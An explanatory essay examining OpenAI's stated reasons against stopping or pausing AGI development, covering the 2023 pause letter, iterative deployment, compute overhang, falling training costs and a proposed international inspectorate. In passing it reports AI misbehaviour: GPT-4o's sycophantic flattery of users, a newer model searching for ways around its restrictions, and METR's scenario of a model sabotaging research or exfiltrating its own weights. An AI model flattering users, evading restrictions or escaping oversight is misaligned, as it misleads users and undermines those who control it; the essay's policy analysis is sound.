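# OpenAI's reasons against stopping the development of AGI

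## What OpenAI wrote about stopping in 2023

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its Charter, which dates to 2018 according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In February 2023 the company instead defined it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The Charter definition is a test of paid work, so a machine might meet it and still be clumsy at unpaid tasks. The 2023 definition is vaguer and probably more demanding, but it provides no test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the mission in *Our principles* (April 2026) without defining AGI.

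OpenAI also explained publicly twice in 2023 why it thought the development of such systems would not and should not stop. It wrote one sentence on this in February and one paragraph in May.

### The sentence of February and the paragraph of May

*Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023), published on February 24, describes in about 1,500 words how OpenAI would prepare for AGI. OpenAI would release successively stronger models so that people could get used to them, work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and press for a worldwide conversation about who governs AGI and who gains from it. The text mentions stopping once, near the beginning. OpenAI acknowledged that AGI would bring serious risks of misuse, accidents and disruption, but wrote that the upside was so great that it did not believe it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever".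 The people building AGI, and everyone else, would therefore have to "figure out how to get it right".

Three months later, on 22 May, Altman and two of his cofounders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, signed OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It concerns superintelligence, which they define as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". Most of it proposes forms of oversight, including an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Near the end, they ask why OpenAI is building this technology despite the dangers they have described. They answer that they expect it to lead to a much better world, and that they believe "it would be unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence".

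Altman wrote in February that society neither could nor should give up AGI "forever", which did not rule out waiting a year, or ten. Nate Soares, executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of OpenAI's harshest critics, had seen the text in draft and later published his notes in *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*. He thought OpenAI was on track "to get everyone killed", but he wrote "+1" beside the sentence about stopping forever. Agreeing with that sentence was consistent with supporting a temporary pause. Elsewhere in the notes he told Altman that if progress in capabilities paused at once, there would be "many years' worth of alignment work" to catch up on, and in March he signed an open letter asking for a pause.

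The February sentence is also about society as a whole, not a single company. OpenAI had already promised in its Charter to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it, but in that case the other project would still develop AGI.

In May, *Governance of superintelligence* made a weaker claim about feasibility. It called stopping "difficult", whereas Altman had earlier written that he did not think a permanent stop was possible. The Independent still ran the headline *ChatGPT creator says AI 'superintelligence' is impossible to stop*. The post also called stopping "risky", but it does not make clear which risk it means. The considerations that follow (falling costs, a growing number of builders, the need for something like worldwide surveillance) nearly all explain why stopping would be difficult. The risk might be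 the surveillance itself, or a halt that only careful developers would obey. Calling the risk unintuitive concedes that most readers would expect stopping to be the safe choice, and the post gives them very little reason to change their minds.

The two texts also have different subjects, so someone could accept everything Altman wrote about AGI in February and still want the world to stop short of superintelligence.

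### Stop, pause and pacing

Much of the disagreement over these sentences comes from people using one word for three different things. *Stopping* means ending the development of AGI or superintelligence permanently, or until a condition is met that may never be met. *Pausing* means halting some training or releases for a limited time, or until a stated safeguard is in place. *Pacing* means slowing the growth of capability, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

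A pause can cover the whole world or only the developers willing to join, and people who favour one kind may doubt the other. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who works on AI risk, wrote in *We're not ready* that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now, but that he was less sure a partial pause would be good. "Pacing" is the newest term. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for the ability to "pace the frontier", meaning the most capable models of the day. According to figures reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), 350 of the early signatures came from OpenAI.

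### Wrong to stop, or unable to

Altman made two independent claims with the phrase "possible or desirable". He held that stopping would be wrong because the world would lose too much, and that it would fail because somebody would build AGI anyway.

Plenty of people have thought a halt good and unattainable. Elon Musk called for a pause in March 2023 and by June was saying that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree", as Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, reported. Senator Cory Booker, in remarks that appear in CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT*, told a hearing that May, "There will be no pause", on the ground that no body existed to enforce one. That is a remark about enforcement. It leaves open whether a pause would be a good thing if somebody could enforce it. (Musk and Booker were talking about pauses, which are easier than stopping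 for good, but the logic is the same.)

The reverse position is just as coherent, though less often heard. Society has held back some technologies, such as human cloning and the editing of inheritable human genes. A person might conclude that a ban on AGI would hold too, and still oppose it because it would prevent advances in medicine and science.

So different evidence bears on each claim. What AI does for health or economic growth matters to whether stopping would be wrong, but has very little bearing on whether inspectors could find a hidden training run. Both claims do rely on the size of the upside, which appears in both of OpenAI's texts. Society would forgo that upside by stopping, and the same upside would tempt somebody to break the ban. If the benefits of AGI turned out to be modest, society would give up less by stopping, and the ban would be easier to maintain.

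The claims also differ in how much they would prove if true. If stopping is a bad idea, that is reason enough not to try, whether or not it would work. If stopping is merely difficult, a person who thinks the danger is serious enough can reply that it is still worth attempting, which is a good reply unless a failed attempt would leave the world worse off than no attempt. And even if somebody will build superintelligence, it doesn't follow that OpenAI should. That conclusion needs a further premise, which OpenAI had supplied in its Charter when it said that to have any influence over how AGI affects society, it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities".

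### The pause letter and Altman's reply

Between the two statements, signatories publicly demanded a pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released that same month. OpenAI has since gone past that limit, launching GPT-5 in August 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough that any system following them would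 be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Musk, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak.

In February 2023, Altman wrote that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published that March, quoted the passage in support of a six-month pause and added, "We agree. That point is now." Nothing in Altman's text ruled out a temporary pause. But the letter went further, saying that laboratories should not build powerful systems until people were "confident that their effects will be positive". On those terms, a pause would become a stop if nobody ever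 gained that confidence.

Altman replied on 13 April, by video at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "There's parts of the thrust that I really agree with," he said, as quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023). He agreed with taking time to study a model's safety, and said OpenAI had spent more than six months doing so between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it. He also agreed that safety standards must rise as capabilities grow. The GPT-4 delay was not quite what the signatories were asking for, because OpenAI had held back a finished model and they wanted nobody to train the next one.

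Altman's main complaint was that the signatories had missed "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) reported. For example, they had left out that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" that raised their own safety issues. He was probably thinking of plugins, the new add-ons that let GPT-4 browse the internet and run code. The criticism is fair, because a limit on training new models leaves a company free to make an existing one more capable. It is also odd coming from the head of a company that was doing this, and in Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* it comes across as close to an admission. Gizmodo called the whole reply "something of a non-answer".

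Altman denied a claim in an earlier version of the letter that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, and he called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect. The Decoder's running record, *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023), reports that he told the Senate on 16 May that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, and told an audience in India in June that there was still "a lot of work to do" before it could start. If OpenAI followed those plans, it did not train GPT-5 at any point in the period the signatories had asked for, although it had not agreed to pause.

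That would still not have been the pause they wanted, because it did not bind OpenAI's rivals and outsiders could not verify it. Google was then developing its own large model, Gemini. In February, analysts at Morgan Stanley had concluded from sales of graphics chips that GPT-5 was already in training, and the public had only Altman's word that it was not.

Altman gave his fullest answer at that same Senate hearing. According to the record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Josh Hawley described the letter as a moratorium on any further AI development. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher who had signed it, corrected him, saying it covered only systems like GPT-5. Hawley then asked Altman whether he would pause. Altman said that "the frame of the letter is wrong". He wanted audits, red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) and safety standards that a model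 must pass before training, "not a calendar-clock pause". He expected that developers would sometimes find something they did not understand and need to pause, "but we don't see that yet". He added that after a six-month pause, he was "not really sure what we do then". The signatories had partly answered this, since they wanted the time spent writing the kind of standards Altman was asking for, but they had not explained what should happen if the standards were not ready in time.

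Altman did not argue in either reply that a pause would be impossible to enforce, and he mentioned the benefits of going ahead only in passing. Business Insider noted that Bill Gates and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had already called a pause impractical and nearly impossible to enforce without governments. Altman's own version of the enforcement argument, about the harder case of stopping for good, appeared in the May statement, six days after the hearing.

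On 30 May Altman signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" like pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists him as a signatory alongside Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, pointed out that the 22-word statement mentions neither the pause nor any other policy, and suspected that this was a large part of its appeal to the heads of AI companies. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said the statement was short because in a longer text "people might object to small details". Signing meant no change of position for Altman, who had written in February that OpenAI would operate as if the risks of AGI were existential. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate*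 (2023) had quoted that line in March, in the week after the pause letter.

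## The case that stopping would be wrong: benefits and gradual release

OpenAI has given four reasons for thinking the world would be worse off if it stopped developing AGI. It argues that the benefits are too large to give up, that releasing AI gradually is safer than building it out of public view, that safety researchers need strong models to study, and that computing power would accumulate during a halt. The first reason is mainly an argument against stopping permanently. The other three concern timing, so they also apply to a pause, though OpenAI's critics doubt that they favour moving quickly.

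### What the world would give up

In February 2023 OpenAI listed the benefits of AGI as abundance, faster economic growth, new scientific knowledge and help for everyone with almost any mental task. It gave no figures, and its later statements make bigger claims but are not much more specific. *How we think about safety and alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) says that almost any challenge "feels surmountable with a sufficiently capable AGI". Altman predicted in April 2026 that AI would dwarf what people could do with steam engines or electricity. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compares AI to the arrival of power lines in rural America in the 1920s. By the end of the century people lived about 23 years longer, which it attributes partly to electrification. Altman and Pachocki now want to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI".

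Comparing AGI to electricity helps us picture the benefits, but it is less useful for deciding whether to continue developing AGI, because nobody thought that electrifying a town might kill everyone in it.

Critics of OpenAI may expect benefits just as large. Nate Soares, in his notes on the draft of the February text, called its list of benefits an understatement and added nanotechnology, uploaded minds and interstellar probes. He disagrees with OpenAI about the danger, and therefore about how much delay is worth accepting. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI would improve the world by the same amount every year for a thousand years. Stopping for good would lose all of that improvement, while a one-year pause would lose a thousandth of it. The pause would therefore be worth having if it lowered the chance of a permanent catastrophe by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Somebody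 who is seriously ill today and might be cured by AGI will weigh the delay differently, as will anyone who cares mostly about people already alive. But the size of the benefits is a much better argument against stopping permanently than against pausing for a year.

By 2026 Altman was also presenting wide access to AI as a safeguard. He wrote that either a "small handful of companies" will control superintelligence or people will hold that power in a decentralised way, which he thinks is much better. Altman and Pachocki added that when power is spread out, more of the world can help build defences, much as societies made cars tolerable with seatbelts, traffic laws and crash tests.

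This argument supports sharing AI once it exists, but it counts against stopping only if a ban would leave control of the technology to a few, such as a government that exempted itself. Access also doesn't give users control. People can use ChatGPT but have no say in how OpenAI changes the model next, and OpenAI is itself one of the few that control the technology.

Soares objected to wide access more bluntly, telling Altman that giving everyone equal access to the first AGIs sounded like "a nuclear bomb in every household". He expects those systems to be capable of overpowering the rest of the world, and would share access only after the period of acute danger had passed. The best reply is that OpenAI has never promised unlimited access. Altman wrote that he could imagine periods when the company would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". That position is sensible, but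 in taking it he concedes that spreading the technology is sometimes more dangerous than restricting it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and gave human empowerment as a reason both to keep building and to limit how far superintelligence outstrips people.

### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

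OpenAI's second reason is that it is better for developers to make mistakes with weak AI systems than with strong ones. They will make some, because nobody can predict how a new kind of AI will behave or what people will do with it. OpenAI therefore wanted to release successively stronger models and learn from each. This would give governments time to write rules and let the public work out what it wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". A laboratory that worked in secret until it had AGI might have only "one shot to get it right".

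The company had not always described its releases this way. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, an early language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, but held back the full version. It feared that people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Many academics thought this fear was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Not much happened after OpenAI released a partial version and, months later, the full model.

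In 2025 OpenAI attributed the "outsized caution" with which it had treated GPT-2 to a mistaken theory. It had pictured AGI as a sudden moment and thought that, until then, it could learn little from weaker systems except how to be careful. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

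Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the GPT-2 decision and disputed this history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that none of the caution was based on the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly, and that OpenAI had practiced iterative deployment by releasing the model in steps and sharing lessons at each one. He feared that under the new account, people would have to provide "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before they could hold anything back.

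Brundage seems to be right about this, since a staged release makes just as much sense if progress is continuous. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, added that critics in 2019 had wanted the full model published at once, and that the point of a staged release is to find out whether a model is harmless while you can still turn it off. He supports iterative deployment for now, as long as developers also use it to find out when to stop. Altman now partly agrees with Brundage. He still calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

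The theory of continuous progress matters more for future models than for GPT-2. Lessons carry over from one model to the next if the two are similar. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would follow that pattern. OpenAI wrote that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

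### What the GPT-4o release revealed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a faulty update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update is a good test of how much a company learns from releasing a model.

OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The problem arose during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

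OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its other tests missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, after two days of general use, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow behaviour problems to block a launch.

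The GPT‑4o sycophancy episode is quite good evidence for OpenAI's view. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and no laboratory can reproduce use on that scale. OpenAI also learned from the episode how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year before.

But testers had noticed something before the launch, and OpenAI overruled them because users were happy. User feedback had also helped cause the fault, so contact with the public was part of the problem as well as part of the correction. The correction was easy because the flattery was obvious and OpenAI could withdraw the model. A fault would not be obvious in a model that concealed its aims, and OpenAI could not withdraw a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download.

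Some failures happen too early for release to reveal them, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and employees can misuse it. A model with unintended goals might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company while staff are still training it or using it internally. Testing a model just before release does nothing about these risks, METR argued, and learning from customers comes even later. It recommended testing earlier, forecasting what a model will be able to do before training it, monitoring internal use, and telling the public more about unreleased models.

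OpenAI has partly answered by stretching the term "iterative deployment" to cover internal use. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a new model exposed failures that evaluations had missed, and counts this as a success for iterative deployment. Monitored, small-scale use is a better way to catch such failures than releasing the model to everyone. But it doesn't help the public get used to the model, which was half of the original argument.

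Soares doubted the "one shot" argument. He told Altman that continually deploying weak systems would not help with the problems he had in mind, because he expected sharp changes in what AI can do regardless of a company's release policy. The argument struck him as "a rationalization for continuing to do the fun/cool work". Perhaps it is, but a convenient reason can also be a good one. The best reply is *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), by the AI researcher Nora Belrose. She agreed that a sudden jump would be terrifying and thought it accounted for nearly all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI. But she considered it unlikely by default, because each increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement than the last. If progress is gradual, each system is only modestly stronger than its predecessor, and researchers can use the well-tested older system to help align the newer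 one.

Years of successful releases can't really settle this disagreement, because Soares was predicting a break that would come later, and both sides would expect the releases before it to be uneventful.

### Alexander on burning time

The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, accepted much of the case for gradual release but complained that OpenAI wasn't practising it. He compared the February statement to a hypothetical one in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat, while it keeps selling oil in the meantime.

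Alexander's main charge was that harmless chatbots "burn timeline". Alignment researchers have to finish their work before superintelligence arrives, and a company that speeds up the field leaves them less time, even if its own products hurt nobody. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031. If the new forecast was right, researchers had eight years instead of twenty, though Alexander thought forecasters had probably overreacted.

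He wrote that someone who really wanted society to adapt would release one AI, wait until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned everything they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot the following February, with GPT-4 to follow shortly. This was gradual only in the sense that OpenAI had not done all the research in secret and released it all at once.

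A rule of waiting until society has "fully" adapted could easily turn a pause into a stop, because nobody can say when that has happened. A weaker rule, such as a fixed interval between models, would avoid this problem, and OpenAI's argument for gradual release supports that kind of rule at least as well as it supports the pace the company chose. By September 2026, Altman was giving a mixed verdict on how well people had adapted. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that "we've had time to collectively wrap our heads around it", and then that the world was overdue for the conversation.

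Alexander also gave the best argument for speed he could think of, which was that a year spent studying a dangerous AI is worth more than a year spent studying a weak one, so it may be wise to hurry now and slow down later. Hadshar and Lintz made a similar argument in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, accepting less time before takeoff in exchange for more time during it. Alexander doubted that the lost time would be recovered later, because OpenAI's rivals had caught up within months and its hurry had sped up the whole field. The plan also required companies to become cautious just as their products became most valuable. OpenAI did write in 2023 that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures", which is the second half of such a plan, but it didn't specify what those junctures would be.

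### Whether safety work needs stronger models

OpenAI's third reason is that safety research benefits from work on capable models. In 2023 it wrote, "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models," and called the separation of safety from capabilities a false dichotomy. It also said that safety progress should speed up relative to capability progress, but did not say how to measure either.

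In 2023 OpenAI saw strong models mainly as something to study, but it now also intends them to help with that research. By 2025 it was using GPT-4 to help moderate content and the reasoning of a later model, o1, to improve that model's own alignment, though it said that using intelligence to align superintelligence was "not yet proven". Altman and Pachocki went further in June 2026 and wrote that sufficient progress on alignment would need AI systems working alongside the researchers. They expected that such systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

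The claim has some historical support. Belrose wrote that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They produced theory, much of which she thinks was useless or misleading. She expects another such "winter" if governments pause development, since researchers could then test ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker systems, which she thought were already fairly well aligned.

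That last judgement has aged badly, since GPT-4o was a later model from the same company and went wrong in an elementary way. Her broader point has held up better. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its earlier models would simply stop when they met a restriction, while its new long-running model often kept looking for ways around it. Researchers confined to the older models would have had much less chance to observe this. (They would also have had no such model to worry about.)

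Soares accepted that the two kinds of work are connected, but thought the backlog of alignment work on existing models was reason enough to wait. Much of that work was in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Alignment researchers who spoke to Alexander also had plenty of work to do. One said the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

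Safety researchers would have a great deal to work with if development stopped today, though they would have had very little if it had stopped in 2018. During a pause on training stronger models, they could still study the existing ones and use them as assistants. OpenAI's third reason therefore gets weaker as models improve, unless the failures that matter most appear only in the next model.

### Compute overhang

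The fourth reason appears in a footnote to the February text, quoted on the forum LessWrong under *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". Timelines are the time left until the first AGI, and takeoff is the progress from there to much stronger systems. A slow takeoff leaves more time to solve the safety problem by experiment. They expected that reaching AGI soon would make coordination easier, and would make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang".

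A compute overhang is computing power that builds up unused while something holds development back. Suppose the largest training run today uses one unit of compute, and the amount available doubles every year. If governments halt larger runs for three years while chipmakers carry on, developers will then have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 units and can jump to a run eight times as large. But a halt might reduce the demand for chips. If available compute grows only 1.3-fold a year, the jump is 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2-fold.

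| Largest training run | No halt | Halt, compute doubles yearly | Halt, compute grows 1.3 times yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After 1 year | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| After 2 years | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| After 3 years, when the halt ends | 8 | 8 | 2.2 |

The halt never produces a larger training run than the world would have had without it. In the doubling case developers return to the old trend, and in the other case they are still at about a quarter of it. The jump may still be dangerous because of its speed. Without a halt, developers would have built models at two and four units and learned from their faults, but after one they go straight from one unit to eight. This argument therefore depends on the case for gradual release. If weak models teach us little about dangerous ones, as Soares believes, then skipping a few of them does little harm.

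The size of the jump in compute also depends on how long the halt lasts. If compute doubles yearly, the six-month pause that the open letter asked for in 2023 would have allowed a jump of about 1.4 times, and a ten-year halt would allow one of about a thousand times. Belrose used a slower rate, based on the computing power that a dollar buys in graphics chips, which doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the gain is about 2.3-fold over three years, 16-fold over ten and 256-fold over twenty. She pointed out that most proposals for a pause would not restrict chip research, and that demand for chips might hold up because they have many other buyers.

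Governments could lift a halt gradually. If they let the largest training run grow fourfold each year after a three-year halt, while available compute kept doubling each year, developers would take another three years to catch up with the available compute. Belrose granted that this would help. But growth would still be faster than if nobody had paused, and she expected politicians to mishandle the schedule.

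The footnote claims that reaching AGI sooner means less spare compute when it arrives, which is a bolder claim than that pauses have drawbacks. One commenter on the LessWrong page found this puzzling, since developers in 2023 had plenty of room to spend more on training, and an early AGI would arrive with all of that room still unused. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* supports the commenter's worry. In that model, if investment hasn't reached its ceiling before takeoff begins, investing more makes the takeoff significantly faster. The model's largest overhang is in software, where better algorithms get more from the same chips, so counting only chips can miss most of the overhang.

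Altman's plans seemed to contradict the footnote within a year. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Garrison Lovely (2024) objected in *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* that this would increase the overhang Altman had claimed to worry about. Cheaper compute speeds up AI even without better understanding. Lovely later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals during 2025.

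In the discussion under the article, a commenter who works on AI chips replied that chips in use are not an overhang. If each new chip goes straight into a working cluster, developers see the effects as they scale up, and no unused capacity accumulates. That answers the narrow charge that the chips would create an overhang. But the footnote's reason for preferring short timelines was that scarce compute would slow the step from the first AGI to something much stronger, and trillions of dollars' worth of extra chips would make compute less scarce even if they were all in use. Developers who found a better algorithm could move those chips over to it. Altman could have argued that the benefits of cheap compute outweigh this risk, but he would then have had to give up the claim that hurrying is the way to get a slow takeoff.

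## The case that stopping would fail: cost, rivals and enforcement

In May 2023 OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. Their reasons were that the upsides are great, the cost of building it is falling, the number of builders is growing, and it is "inherently part of the technological path we are on".

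As costs fall, more of the people tempted by those upsides could defy a ban. OpenAI's remark about the technological path implies that ordinary work on chips and software brings superintelligence closer even if nobody is aiming for it. OpenAI gave no figures for any of this, but researchers have since measured some of it.

### How far apart the builders are

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on that scale. The top ten, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 points of one another, or roughly four months of progress. If OpenAI alone had stopped training in late 2025, another developer would probably have reached its level of capability by the following spring.

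One company can't prevent AGI by giving up its own work. A law that bound every company would be more effective, because the companies at the frontier are few enough to police. The greater threat to a ban is people who could build AGI in secret, and their number depends largely on how much compute it takes.

### A limit that erodes

Developers keep getting the same capability from less compute by improving their training methods and data. Ho and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how fast this happens. In the model, capability equals k × log(F) + b, where F is the number of operations in the training run, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, each trained with its own fixed recipe, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore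 falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, in two years. Suppose governments ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and never change the limit:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after two years | Years until the result fits under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | Never |
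| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 |
| 50 times | 4 × 10²² | 1.2 |

The top and bottom rows are the two ends of Ho and colleagues' range, so the figure of six is very uncertain. They also assumed that better methods help equally at every scale, which may be wrong. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations do little for small training runs and a lot for large ones. If so, a limit that kept everyone to small runs would also deny them part of the gain from better methods, and it would erode more slowly than the table suggests.

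In its premise, OpenAI also conflates the cost of matching an old model, which falls quickly, with the cost of building a model better than any that exists. Lehane (2025), writing to the White House as OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, said that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. If so, each equal gain in intelligence multiplies the cost. Nobody knows what superintelligence would cost, but the first attempt may well need the world's largest data centres, which are hard to hide.

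The falling cost of old results is therefore mainly a problem for a ban that has to last. The gain during a one-year pause would be sixfold. At the same rate, the gain over ten years would be about sixty-million-fold. That rate probably wouldn't continue for so long, but even a small part of that gain would make any fixed limit ineffective.

Recent figures from OpenAI's rival Anthropic suggest that the erosion is already under way. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of them had set records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms.

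Anthropic once supported 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation in California. Its cofounder Sam McCandlish now says that this threshold alone would miss some strong models and that the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may have used more compute, and that the damage to such agreements depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Both points are right, but a limit of 10²⁶ would still have been too high.

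### Whether a halt would slow the gains

These calculations all assume that researchers keep improving their methods as fast as before while governments restrict training. Progress might slow, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use compute.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model where the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If a halt cut research compute to a tenth but left the researchers in place, progress would slow to 0.1^0.45, or about 35 percent, of its former speed. A sixfold yearly gain would fall to about 1.9-fold, and the limit of 10²⁴ in the table would last a little over seven years instead of 2.6. It would last longer if many researchers also left the field.

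That is a substantial reprieve, but only a halt that covers research as well as large training runs would provide it. If governments capped the size of each run but let companies keep all their chips, the companies could use them for thousands of smaller experiments. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, with a definition that deliberately counts too much rather than too little.

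AI can also supply the labour in Tadepalli's formula. METR studied this at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Tadepalli thinks that extra research compute explains more of it and puts AI's share below half. Outsiders will find this hard to judge because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Either way, developers could keep using existing models to look for better algorithms even if training new ones were banned.

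### The inspectorate OpenAI proposed

In the same post of May 2023, OpenAI described an international authority that it thought the world would probably need. The authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold, perhaps of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, limit how widely developers deployed them, and set security requirements. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of what the authority might one day require, and individual countries could then put those parts into law.

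OpenAI wanted companies and open-source projects to remain free to build models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. The international authority it proposed would focus on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say. OpenAI judged the risks of 2023's AI systems to be comparable to those of other internet technologies.

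The International Atomic Energy Agency, the model for this authority, has a mixed record. Quartz pointed out that North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors and left the agency in 1994. It also reported that the agency's director general said in 2019 that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology were making it hard to keep up with inspections.

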